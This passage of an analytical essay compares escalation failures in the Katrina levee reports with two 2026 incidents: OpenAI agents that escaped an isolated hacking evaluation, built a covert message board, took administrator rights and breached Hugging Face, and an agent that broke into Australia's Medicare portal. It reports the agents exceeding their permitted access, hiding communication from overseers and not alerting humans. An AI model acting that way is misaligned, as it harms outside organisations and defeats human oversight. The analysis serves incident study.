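None of this explains why DHS leaders and the White House discounted the reports that arrived. The Coast Guard's message and the advisers' e-mails both got through. Bahamonde telephoned Brown after his flights and later helped arrange a conference call with FEMA headquarters. Broderick told investigators that he would have asked for more detail if he had received the 9:30 spot report. Bahamonde could have supplied that detail, and he had a working telephone. Somebody in Washington could probably have made a two-minute call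 to check the report on Monday night, unlike the duty officer in the imaginary dam example, whose line was dead.

### Sandbags and buses

Rapuano argued that confirming a breach on Monday would have changed nothing, because nobody could repair the levees overnight and search and rescue was already under way. He was probably right about the repairs. The Corps knew the city had flooded without hearing it from the White House, and its work still began only on Wednesday. Crews had no access roads along the tops of the levees, so helicopters dropped sandbags while contractors built a road to the 17th Street breach. Closing that breach took about a week.

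The House committee found that the first federal decision to obtain buses for the evacuation came on Tuesday, when Phil Parr, a FEMA official at the Superdome, saw water reaching the building and realised it would soon be surrounded. He asked for hundreds of buses, which didn't arrive in large numbers until Thursday. The committee argues in *A Failure of Initiative* that the White House could have helped start the evacuation sooner. White House staff later helped arrange shelter for 15,000 people in Arkansas once they knew what the city needed.

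The committee may overstate how much time this would have saved. According to Senator Joseph Lieberman, a National Guard general testified that FEMA had promised buses before the storm, and again on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. If FEMA couldn't get the buses it had already promised, believing Bahamonde on Monday night would have helped only if someone with more authority than FEMA had stepped in.

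The government also had a plan that didn't depend on confirming the breach. Under the National Response Plan's annex for catastrophes, agencies were to begin their response without waiting for a credible picture of the situation, which might take 24 to 48 hours or longer. Chertoff never invoked the annex, and DHS later maintained that it applied only to disasters that came with little or no notice.

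Some officials in the field started sending help without waiting for requests. On Thursday morning Craig Fugate, Florida's emergency director, wrote to Bill Carwile, FEMA's coordinator in Mississippi, that he was buying water and ice for the Mississippi coast even though he wasn't sure he had an official assignment. Carwile told him he was doing the right thing and promised to deal with the paperwork later.

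## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: warnings that did not reach the people in charge

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack software inside an isolated environment. Some of the agents left that environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

The people who noticed trouble had working links to the people who could stop the tests. The known failures were in monitoring, hand-overs between teams and the choice of channel. During Hurricane Katrina, officials in Washington received reports of the levee breaches but doubted them. OpenAI's staff saw agents getting round their restrictions more than six weeks before the attack, and nobody seems to have doubted it. But by the company's own account, the leaders who handled a related incident in early July didn't know what their colleagues had seen.

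### Three findings in six weeks

Most of the evidence about these warnings comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August and its shorter account from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

In May OpenAI was training new research models. In many of the training tasks, the agents were not allowed to go online or communicate with one another. On 12 May an agent left a note on an internal server that supplied software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board. By 26 May agents were also using it to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say what, if anything, the team did next.

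On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which succeed. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI, the evaluation was using the package server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.

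The agents already had more control than the staff seem to have realised. They had obtained administrator rights on the server the evening before, and kept them for more than a week. On 4 July their traffic overloaded the server and took it down. The next day, responders trying to restore it found an account and software that nobody had authorised, and opened a security incident. If the agents had generated less traffic, responders might have found them much later.

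Over 5 and 6 July the security team revoked the agents' credentials, closed the route to administrator rights and built a replacement server, which also cleared the message board. OpenAI says that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. The company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC, and they had a new message board by the following afternoon.

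### Two investigations of one attack

OpenAI mentions no alert on its own side while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it had detected the intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out. It didn't yet know whose system it was.

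On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI's responders had found that somebody had taken over a server used by the company's agents. Anyone who knew this, and also knew that agents had been reaching the internet since May, had good reason to ask whether the attacker was one of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's account of the contact does not include this question.

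The alert that finally led OpenAI to discover its part in the Hugging Face attack came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and concerned unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. The agents that set off the alert were breaking into OpenAI's own network, a separate intrusion that OpenAI says did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack.

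On 20 July responders found credentials for Hugging Face accounts in files that agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own incident. It added that its investigators had come across the name of OpenAI's package server and the outside account where the agents kept their files. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI connected the two incidents only through this contact. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

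This was good confirmation by NATO's standard for grade 1, because the two companies found the same credentials independently, one among the attacker's files and the other while investigating the theft. But it was an incidental result of a request to replace some passwords. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first saw the server's name. If Hugging Face had already seen it by 17 July, a more specific enquiry that day might have connected the investigations three days earlier, before the agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster.

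### Nine days, 22 days or 55

The length of the escalation delay depends on which event starts the clock and what counts as a response.

| Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees the board and the internet access | 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face | About 55 days |
| 27 June: a security alert leads to ExploitGym | 19 July: responders begin stopping ExploitGym | 22 days |
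| 11 July: agents first extract data from Hugging Face's servers | 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face | 9 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC: a new alert | 19 July, 17:37 UTC: responders begin stopping ExploitGym | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The 22 days include a pause, since OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July after dealing with the server.

The time between each finding and the attack on 11 July matters more for prevention than the total delay. In May, the team saw the forbidden internet access about 46 days before the attack. The on-call staff gave their advice 14 days before it, and responders found the compromised server six days before it. The intrusion at Hugging Face was already over by 13 July, so the delay from then until 20 July did not prolong it, but it left agents free to attack OpenAI's own systems.

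The recognition lag for the Hugging Face attack was nine days, while the notification lag was less than a day. Hugging Face already knew about the break-in and had been able to defend itself, so on 20 July it mainly learned who was responsible.

The delay looks worse for OpenAI if it is counted from May. On 13 May an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed access token, a kind of password, to look for a file. On 26 May other agents used exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a program there. OpenAI has found no evidence that the May incidents were connected to the July attack. Even so, agents were using other people's accounts on an outside platform, and OpenAI doesn't say when it noticed this or when it told anyone affected. If those affected first learned of it from the report of 26 August, they found out 92 days after the second incident.

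The delay on 19 July was five and a half hours rather than weeks, but the agents worked quickly. At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, they used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a company store. At 15:59 they gained full control of a machine that the package server ran on. OpenAI reports when the delay started and ended, but not how much of it was spent noticing the alert, understanding it, getting permission or shutting things down.

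The timing may have mattered, because all three warnings from the monitoring systems came when fewer people would normally be at work. One alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Another came on Saturday 27 June, and responders discovered the compromised server on the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend. OpenAI doesn't say where its responders were or how many were on duty.

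Stopping all work with the models took longer still. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. That report was wrong, and on 29 July, six days later, they had to shut down one more version, which had been getting little use.

### Checking OpenAI's account

OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of AI systems, to investigate what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the main board from the evening of 8 July to the end of 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The board carried almost ten messages a minute,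 about three times the traffic at XIII Corps's signal office on the Somme. All of this passed through OpenAI's own server, but OpenAI does not describe anyone reading it at the time.

The agents were also the first to observe the attack. Some wrote in their reasoning that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, points out in a letter to OpenAI that none of them alerted a human. In effect, the reporting chain began with a monitoring tool because the first observers were taking part in the attack.

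The investigation provides much less evidence about what people knew. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at the week from 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the training incidents in May and OpenAI's own investigation. They didn't see the company's technical report before publication and did not try to confirm it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, though they say it withheld nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also say they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

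Reuters reported some of the story in July, before OpenAI published its report. The Reuters investigation, which appears in Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, relied on people familiar with the matter and on Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the investigation contained "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when Reuters asked what they were.

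Much of the Reuters account agrees with what OpenAI published a month later. Sources told Reuters that staff had found notes explaining how agents could escape their restrictions, that OpenAI realised it was responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement, and that the decisive clues emerged over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. But Reuters described a single rogue agent, and Wijk and colleagues counted hundreds. One Reuters source also made the serious but thinly supported claim that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests.

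The accounts also differ on when the companies first spoke. Wolf and three other people told Reuters it was on or around 20 July, while OpenAI says it made its enquiry as a customer on 17 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* lists that enquiry under 16 July. Wolf and OpenAI may both be right, because a customer's question could have gone to a support desk without Wolf hearing of it or counting it as contact about the hack. If he didn't hear of it, word of the enquiry didn't travel far inside Hugging Face either.

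Hugging Face's evidence is strongest on the attack itself. Wolf put the intrusion between 11 and 13 July, which agrees with OpenAI's log, but Fortune (2026) reported that agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July. Using that date would lengthen the recognition lag from nine days to eleven. Part of the confusion may come from Hugging Face's detailed timeline of 27 July. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company later corrected the attack length it had given. Dubach thinks the company was right to leave the extent of the damage open in its first notice, since it was still finding out. The early notice also gave OpenAI something to respond to within a day.

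OpenAI remains the only detailed source on the warnings in May and June. Its admissions are embarrassing, which makes them easier to believe, but nobody outside the company has checked who passed what to whom, or why staff made the decisions they did.

### Why the warnings went no further

OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' behaviour didn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. This is plausible. Researchers who train models see them cheat all the time, and OpenAI calls such cheating common and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed. An agent using forbidden tools to find a file could have looked to them like one more case. Security staff would expect a hacking evaluation to produce activity that looks like hacking. Each group could therefore explain the behaviour as routine, much as officials in Washington had attributed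 the flooding of New Orleans to a normal hurricane.

The ordinary explanation on 27 June, that ExploitGym was the source of the port sweep, was true but incomplete. It didn't explain why a supposedly isolated test was exploring the company's network, or rule out that the test had escaped its isolation.

The on-call staff could also have stopped the run as a precaution with fairly little disruption. Suppose that an escape would do 100 times as much harm as stopping a harmless run. By the formula C/(C + H), they should have stopped the run if there was more than about a 1% chance that it was dangerous. Even someone who was 95% sure that nothing was wrong should have stopped it. These figures are invented, and the argument weakens if such alerts were frequent, because stopping for every one could have made security testing impossible. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts its staff handled,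 but Reuters' sources said that the company ran several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

But the staff could have let the run continue and still told the research and security leaders that agents had built a message board. Telling them would have taken a few minutes, and a false alarm would have done almost no harm.

Nobody appears to have been responsible for the problem across teams. One team had seen the board and the internet access in May, the on-call staff had traced suspicious activity to an evaluation in June, and the leaders in July knew about a compromised server. Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy fits this case better than it fits Challenger. The history the leaders lacked would have changed what the July finding meant. Fixing the flaw and rebuilding the server is a sensible response to an attacker who has used one flaw, but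 agents that have spent six weeks looking for ways round their restrictions are likely to look for another. These agents found one within a day of the restart.

The advice on 27 June also closed the matter. It addressed only whether the run had to stop, and no rule seems to have required anyone to look again or tell anyone else afterwards. This goes further than the usual uncertainty absorption, in which a relay at least passes on a conclusion. During Katrina, the label "unconfirmed" had marked the levee reports as still needing to be checked. A timeout could have kept this matter open too, for example by requiring a second team to review the decision within two days. That review would have been due by 29 June, while the agents still had administrator rights.

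Stopping the run in June might not have prevented the attack. The model that did most of the damage had been in training while agents had access to the board and the internet, and OpenAI thinks the training reinforced its habit of using improvised channels. Ending one evaluation would not have removed that habit before the next. A report to the right people might have delayed the next evaluation until they understood the behaviour, which would have been more useful than stopping a single run.

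OpenAI argues that its current system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have shortened the recognition lag considerably. But the June alert reached a person two weeks before the attack, and that person's team identified the right evaluation. A faster alert helps only if the recipient has to act on it or pass it on. The company's new escalation rules are also meant to ensure that.

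### Hindsight, and what OpenAI hasn't explained

OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's caveat is partly fair, because anyone working backwards from the attack will pick out the three findings that mattered and ignore the many that led nowhere. Nobody in late May could have foreseen that Hugging Face's servers would be the target. The caveat is much weaker for early July, when evaluations resumed two days after responders had proof that somebody had taken over a server.

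OpenAI doesn't say whether the team in May wrote anything down or told anyone. Nor does it say who received the on-call staff's advice in June, what reasons they gave, or who approved the restart on 7 July. The statement that the board was "not apparent" to leaders could mean that nobody told them about it, or that somebody did and they didn't understand.

The description of 27 June raises a similar problem. Taken literally, it means that responders recognised the message board that day and the information was lost between them and the leaders within eight days, so the remedy would be better hand-overs. But OpenAI may have been describing the evaluation with knowledge it gained later, and the responders may have seen only a port sweep. In that case, the remedy would be better diagnosis.

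Neither the May sighting nor the June alert appears in the technical report's table of key events, which has dozens of entries, or in the shorter account's timeline, which skips from 26 June to 4 July. The table mostly records what the agents did, which may explain the omission, but it also includes what responders did on 5, 19 and 20 July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the processes and practices that shaped its response.

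Politicians have also asked about these gaps. Casar objects that OpenAI let evaluations continue after both the June alert and the July incident, although they stopped briefly in July. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he called it "reckless" that OpenAI hadn't taken more drastic action once researchers knew about the agents, and complained that the company had redacted important details. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that he gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions, and finds support for the charge of recklessness in OpenAI's own account of what happened in May. The charge would be harder to sustain against the people who approved the restart if they knew nothing about the events in May. But they knew about the compromised server, which was already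 reason to wait.

Hawley's subcommittee, part of the Senate committee that investigated the response to Katrina, held a hearing on 30 September. Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Much of the discussion was about whether AI companies should pay for damage their systems cause. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, asked companies and the government to publish more about such incidents. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

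Employees could fill some of the gaps, but whether they can raise concerns without being punished is in dispute. In September OpenAI fired three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and that it hadn't punished them for raising concerns, an account the researchers reject, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. ynet's *אחרי פרשות סוכני ה-AI* reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, but it found no sign that the firings were connected to that investigation. At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said that strong internal policies protect employees who report safety concerns (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*).

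ynet also cites a New York Times report that senior people at OpenAI had ignored employees' warnings about its safety procedures. OpenAI rejected the claim that it takes risks lightly and pointed to its internal channels for reporting problems. If any of those warnings concerned the agents' message board or internet access, the people in charge would have had the information and discounted it. That would contradict OpenAI's account of July, but ynet doesn't connect the warnings to these tests.

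## The Medicare portal breach, 2026: three months from event to prime minister

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister's office learned of it 92 days later. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled nearly 100 pages of e-mails and text messages in the Australian parliament. Outsiders can use them to trace the news through the government almost day by day, which they cannot do for the warnings inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

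No line was cut in this case either. The known failures lay in monitoring, in hand-overs between teams and in the choice of channel.

### Ninety-two days in three parts

The agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal OpenAI test. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, compiled a timeline from the tabled documents. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between 4 and 5 a.m. it turned to the Medicare statistics portal, which belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It got in and retrieved public and non-public data.

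| Australian Eastern time | Step | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI e-mails a public tip-off mailbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the e-mail in a daily sweep of the mailbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and escalate it as "low" impact | 88 |
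| 17 September | The agency's security chief briefs Gallagher's advisers | 90 |
| 19 September | Gallagher's team tells the prime minister's office | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

The recognition lag was 54 days, the notification lag was 29, and the government's own chain took the other nine. So 83 of the 92 days, or 90%, had passed before OpenAI sent any message. Even if the government had passed the e-mail up instantly, the prime minister's office would have learned of the breach 83 days after it happened. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the government had still taken nine days, the office would have known by 21 August.

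The boundary between the first two parts is uncertain because OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August and may have done so earlier. An earlier date would shorten the recognition lag and lengthen the notification lag equally, without changing the 83 days. The second boundary is also debatable. If an outsider counts as told only when somebody reads the message, the notification lag was 30 days and the government's share was eight days.

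By the strict definition, the escalation delay ended before the news reached the prime minister's office. Executives at Services Australia had the authority to take the portal offline, and did so at 6 p.m. on 15 September, day 88. But they couldn't complain to OpenAI's chief executive on Australia's behalf or propose a new law.

Some retellings changed the date of the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* gives 18 June, which is correct for San Francisco, where it was late morning and a day earlier than in Australia. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* attributes the date 18 July to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, but he says June in the official transcript, Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). The July date would give a recognition lag of 25 days, less than half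 the real one.

### Old logs and a late search

Neither organisation noticed the break-in at the time, although both had the means to. The portal had refused the agent's requests before the agent got around the refusals, and OpenAI kept records of what its agents did. Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

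OpenAI found the incident by reviewing old records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company began an extensive review of its models' unintended actions after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI discovered its part in that attack on 20 July, so about a month of the recognition lag had probably passed before anyone started looking. The review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, and finding one break-in within about three weeks was reasonably quick. Most of the 54 days therefore seem to have passed because nobody checked in June, though this is uncertain because OpenAI hasn't said when the review started.

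Without that review, the breach might never have been recognised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before the Australian parliament's committee on AI on 6 October and agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't written to the agency. By then the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents.

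### Waiting for the facts

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon gave the committee the same reason. He also said the company's response "was not good enough" and that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information".

The explanation is less convincing because Services Australia was better placed to check than OpenAI. OpenAI knew what its agent had tried, but Services Australia had the server. The agency's staff began validating the report on a Monday and confirmed the vulnerability by Tuesday, with help from penetration testers, who break into systems to find their weak points. OpenAI had waited 29 days, when it could have sent a short warning in August and kept investigating. Unlike the director in the dam example,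 it didn't have to choose between acting and checking.

The portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI recorded the incident, with a vulnerability another intruder could have exploited. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said in November that AI had cut the typical time between discovering a vulnerability and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That figure may not apply to an obscure statistics site, but Services Australia still bore the risk of the delay without knowing there was one.

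OpenAI had reason to check quickly that the break-in was real before reporting it, but that doesn't obviously justify taking four weeks. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. If it had sent each of them every suspicious log entry, many of the warnings would have been false, and security teams would soon have learned to ignore them.

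OpenAI also had no obligation to notify Services Australia, promptly or at all. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their own discretion.

OpenAI had better routes to the government than the one it chose. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in California in early September. According to HeadTopics, this was about a week before the government received formal notice. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident about three weeks before the meeting. If Altman knew about it, he passed up a chance to tell a senior minister in person. If nobody had briefed him, the report had also stalled inside OpenAI before reaching the person with the easiest access to the Australian government. Better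 rules for notifying outsiders would fix the first problem but not the second.

### A message to the tip-off mailbox

OpenAI's security team sent the e-mail of 10 September to Services Australia's public address for reporting security flaws. The team wrote that a model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI used AI to help write the e-mail.

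OpenAI's message was fairly good as a vulnerability report. It was specific, named the model's maker and offered more detail, and the mailbox was a normal place to send it. But OpenAI was also reporting an intrusion by its own agent. An outside researcher who finds a vulnerability may have no other way to report it, whereas OpenAI had staff in Australia, whom the government's cyber agency contacted without apparent difficulty on 16 September. Albanese called both the delay and the manner of notification unacceptable, and his objection to the mailbox seems fair.

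The e-mail left San Francisco at 9:42 a.m. and reached Australia at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday. Staff found it 35 and a half hours later, in Friday's 2:12 p.m. sweep. If they check the mailbox at the same time every day, a message should wait 24 hours at most, and they would have found this one on Thursday afternoon, after half a day. They must have skipped Thursday's sweep, done it before the e-mail arrived or overlooked the message. OpenAI had no reply on Thursday and doesn't appear to have telephoned. A timeout on either side would have caught the delay, but would have saved only a day.

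The weekend caused a longer delay. Staff began triaging the e-mail on Friday afternoon but didn't start validating it until Monday. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, and its analysts worked on the report on Monday night, but the published timeline doesn't record them working on it on Saturday or Sunday. Round-the-clock staffing at the centre can't shorten a delay if the report is with a team that closes for the weekend.

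### What "low" measured

Staff marked the incident's impact as "low" when they escalated it on 15 September. A written submission to Gallagher three days later repeated the label. It reported no current evidence that anyone had accessed, altered or deleted patient records, personal information or credentials, and described the breach as having no regulatory implications.

The label is still accurate for the data exposed. The portal contained aggregate statistics on health spending and drug subsidies. When the government announced the breach, Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and said the information had since become public. In November, Albanese still described the incident as minor for personal privacy.

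But Marles also called the breach "utterly unacceptable", referring to the agent's behaviour. The portal had denied the agent access, and it broke in although nobody had asked it to. He compared this to climbing a fence, though he conceded that the fence wasn't very high. He said it was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the Australian government's systems. An impact rating based on leaked records would be the same whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent that its owner couldn't control.

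The rating also did not account for what the agent could have done. It could run instructions on the server and had written a file there. The harm was small because the agent was looking for statistics on medicines. A criminal with the same access might have done more harm, though officials believed the wider network was safe.

Staff also assigned the label early. On 18 September the agency's security team was still checking logs to make sure the agent had done only what OpenAI described. Gallagher later said that officials weren't confident they knew what it had been doing until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. So when staff chose "low", they had confirmed that the hole existed but were still relying heavily on OpenAI's account of how its agent had used it. NATO's separate grades for source and content would have distinguished what staff had confirmed from what OpenAI had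 told them. The submission to the minister preserved some of the doubt with the word "currently", but the label "low" did not.

It is harder to establish how much the label slowed the report. After choosing it, officials decided to tell Gallagher's office at a "regular catchup" two days later, and the submission was "for noting", meaning that it required no decision. But Gallagher requested an "urgent formal meeting" on the day her advisers heard, which suggests that people above the agency would have wanted the news sooner.

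But the label didn't stop the agency from acting. At 5:26 p.m. on 15 September it informed the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency, and 34 minutes later it closed the portal. The label had no effect on the 83 days before the e-mail. It can explain at most the four days from 15 to 19 September, and writing briefings would have taken some of that time anyway.

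Handling the breach as a cyber incident may have affected who was told more than how soon they were told. Australia's AI Safety Institute had opened in early 2026. On 19 September someone in Gallagher's office texted Garrett McDonald, the agency's security chief, to ask whether he had involved the institute. He said he hadn't, because the effort had gone into getting the matter "nailed down from a cyber incident perspective", and offered to contact the institute the following week. The minister's representative suggested Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

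McDonald's priorities were sensible for a security chief dealing with a website vulnerability. But they meant that the institute, which existed to study the behaviour of AI systems, did not hear about the AI agent until four days after the portal closed. The National Cyber Security Coordinator also heard only on 19 September, although ASD had known since the 15th. People treated a new kind of event as a familiar one, as they had at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, and in this case reported it to those who handled the familiar kind.

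Albanese travelled to California on 18 September to meet technology leaders, according to The Straits Times. His office learned of the breach the next day. If the government's reporting chain had taken a week instead of nine days, he could have known about the breach before he left.

### Telling the public

Gallagher's staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first. On 18 September one of them told McDonald that OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents and had promised to publish those that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days. McDonald replied that he would try to get OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about Medicare without the government's consent.

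The public heard on 24 September, two weeks after the e-mail and five days after the prime minister's office. Gallagher said officials needed the technical briefing to be sure of the facts, which resembles Kwon's explanation for OpenAI's delay. The government has the better case because the portal was already offline while it waited and the public could do little with the news, whereas in August Services Australia could still have closed the portal.

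OpenAI published a written apology on 29 September and announced an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Kwon apologised again at the hearing on 6 October and described new internal measures for dealing with rogue agents. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

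The government also set up its own taskforce and a "rapid review" under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered reporting thresholds and pathways, how agencies escalate AI incidents, and what AI companies should have to tell the government. ASD and Services Australia, which had both handled the report, took part in reviewing the government's handling of it.

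On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It didn't publish the report or its findings, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites the Guardian. As a result, nobody outside the government knows whether the reviewers thought the "low" label was a mistake, why Thursday's sweep missed the e-mail, or why the agency's systems didn't detect the intrusion. The documents tabled two weeks later remain the best public evidence on those nine days, though they show more about what officials did than about their reasons.

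Even the recommendations sounded firmer as news of them spread. The third was for the government to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting". CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* opens by saying that Australia *will* make companies report immediately. CNA may have been describing the government's wider plans, since Albanese had also promised a regulator and legislation in 2027, but a reader would think the reviewers had decided more than they had.

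Marles said in September that the breach raised questions about whether somebody had broken the law. According to HeadTopics, the Australian Federal Police later told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Delays in other incidents

Other AI companies have had similar incidents, but few have published enough dates to calculate the same lags. According to Sibenco, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests in which they had unintended internet access. Anadolu Agency's report from July 2026 dates the earliest of those tests to April. The table compares this disclosure with OpenAI's two cases and leaves unknown lags blank.

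| Incident | Recognition lag | Notification lag | Event to public disclosure of the company's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 54 days | 29 days | 97 days |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 9 days | Less than a day | 10 days |
| Anthropic, three organisations | | | About three months or more for the earliest |

The Hugging Face row looks best largely because the victim caught the intruder, which gave OpenAI an attack to match against its own records. In the Medicare case the victim had noticed nothing, so OpenAI had to find the incident without help and could decide when to mention it.

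Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the October hearing that the company would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it detected something similar. That promise can't be compared with what the company did earlier in the year because the relevant cells in Anthropic's row are blank. Orr also said that Anthropic had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none.

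The table includes only incidents that somebody discovered and disclosed, and only a few of those, since OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations. The lags are therefore a poor way to rank companies, because a company that never checked its old runs would have no long lags to report. OpenAI's 54-day lag is on record because the company went back through runs from June, and the same search could turn up older incidents with longer lags.

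## Rules for escalating a report that cannot yet be confirmed

OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach. It said it was checking the facts, and it had no legal duty to report sooner. Four kinds of rule can keep an unconfirmed report moving. An organisation can let the report skip levels, let the person nearest the event act on it, or take a safe action automatically after a fixed time. A government can also set a deadline for telling outsiders. All of these rules produce some false alarms, and people who get too many respond more slowly.

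The known failures in the two 2026 OpenAI cases were in monitoring, hand-overs between teams and the choice of channel. No line was cut in either case, so the cases show whether a rule would have made people use links that already worked.

### Skipping levels

Van Creveld's *Command in War* uses the term "directed telescope" for people who answer to the commander alone and whom he can send to look at any part of his army, the enemy or the ground. A commander needs them because routine reports tell him only what his staff put in them. Napoleon used senior adjutants and younger orderly officers in this way. Van Creveld thought a commander should use routine reports to work out what to ask, and the directed telescope to find the answers.

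An organisation needs both directed telescopes, which are observers sent by the person at the top to inspect something, and a bypass channel that lets the person at the bottom make contact first. A director won't send anybody to inspect a dam that he has no reason to worry about, so the dam keeper needs a way to reach him, such as his telephone number on a card in the keeper's hut.

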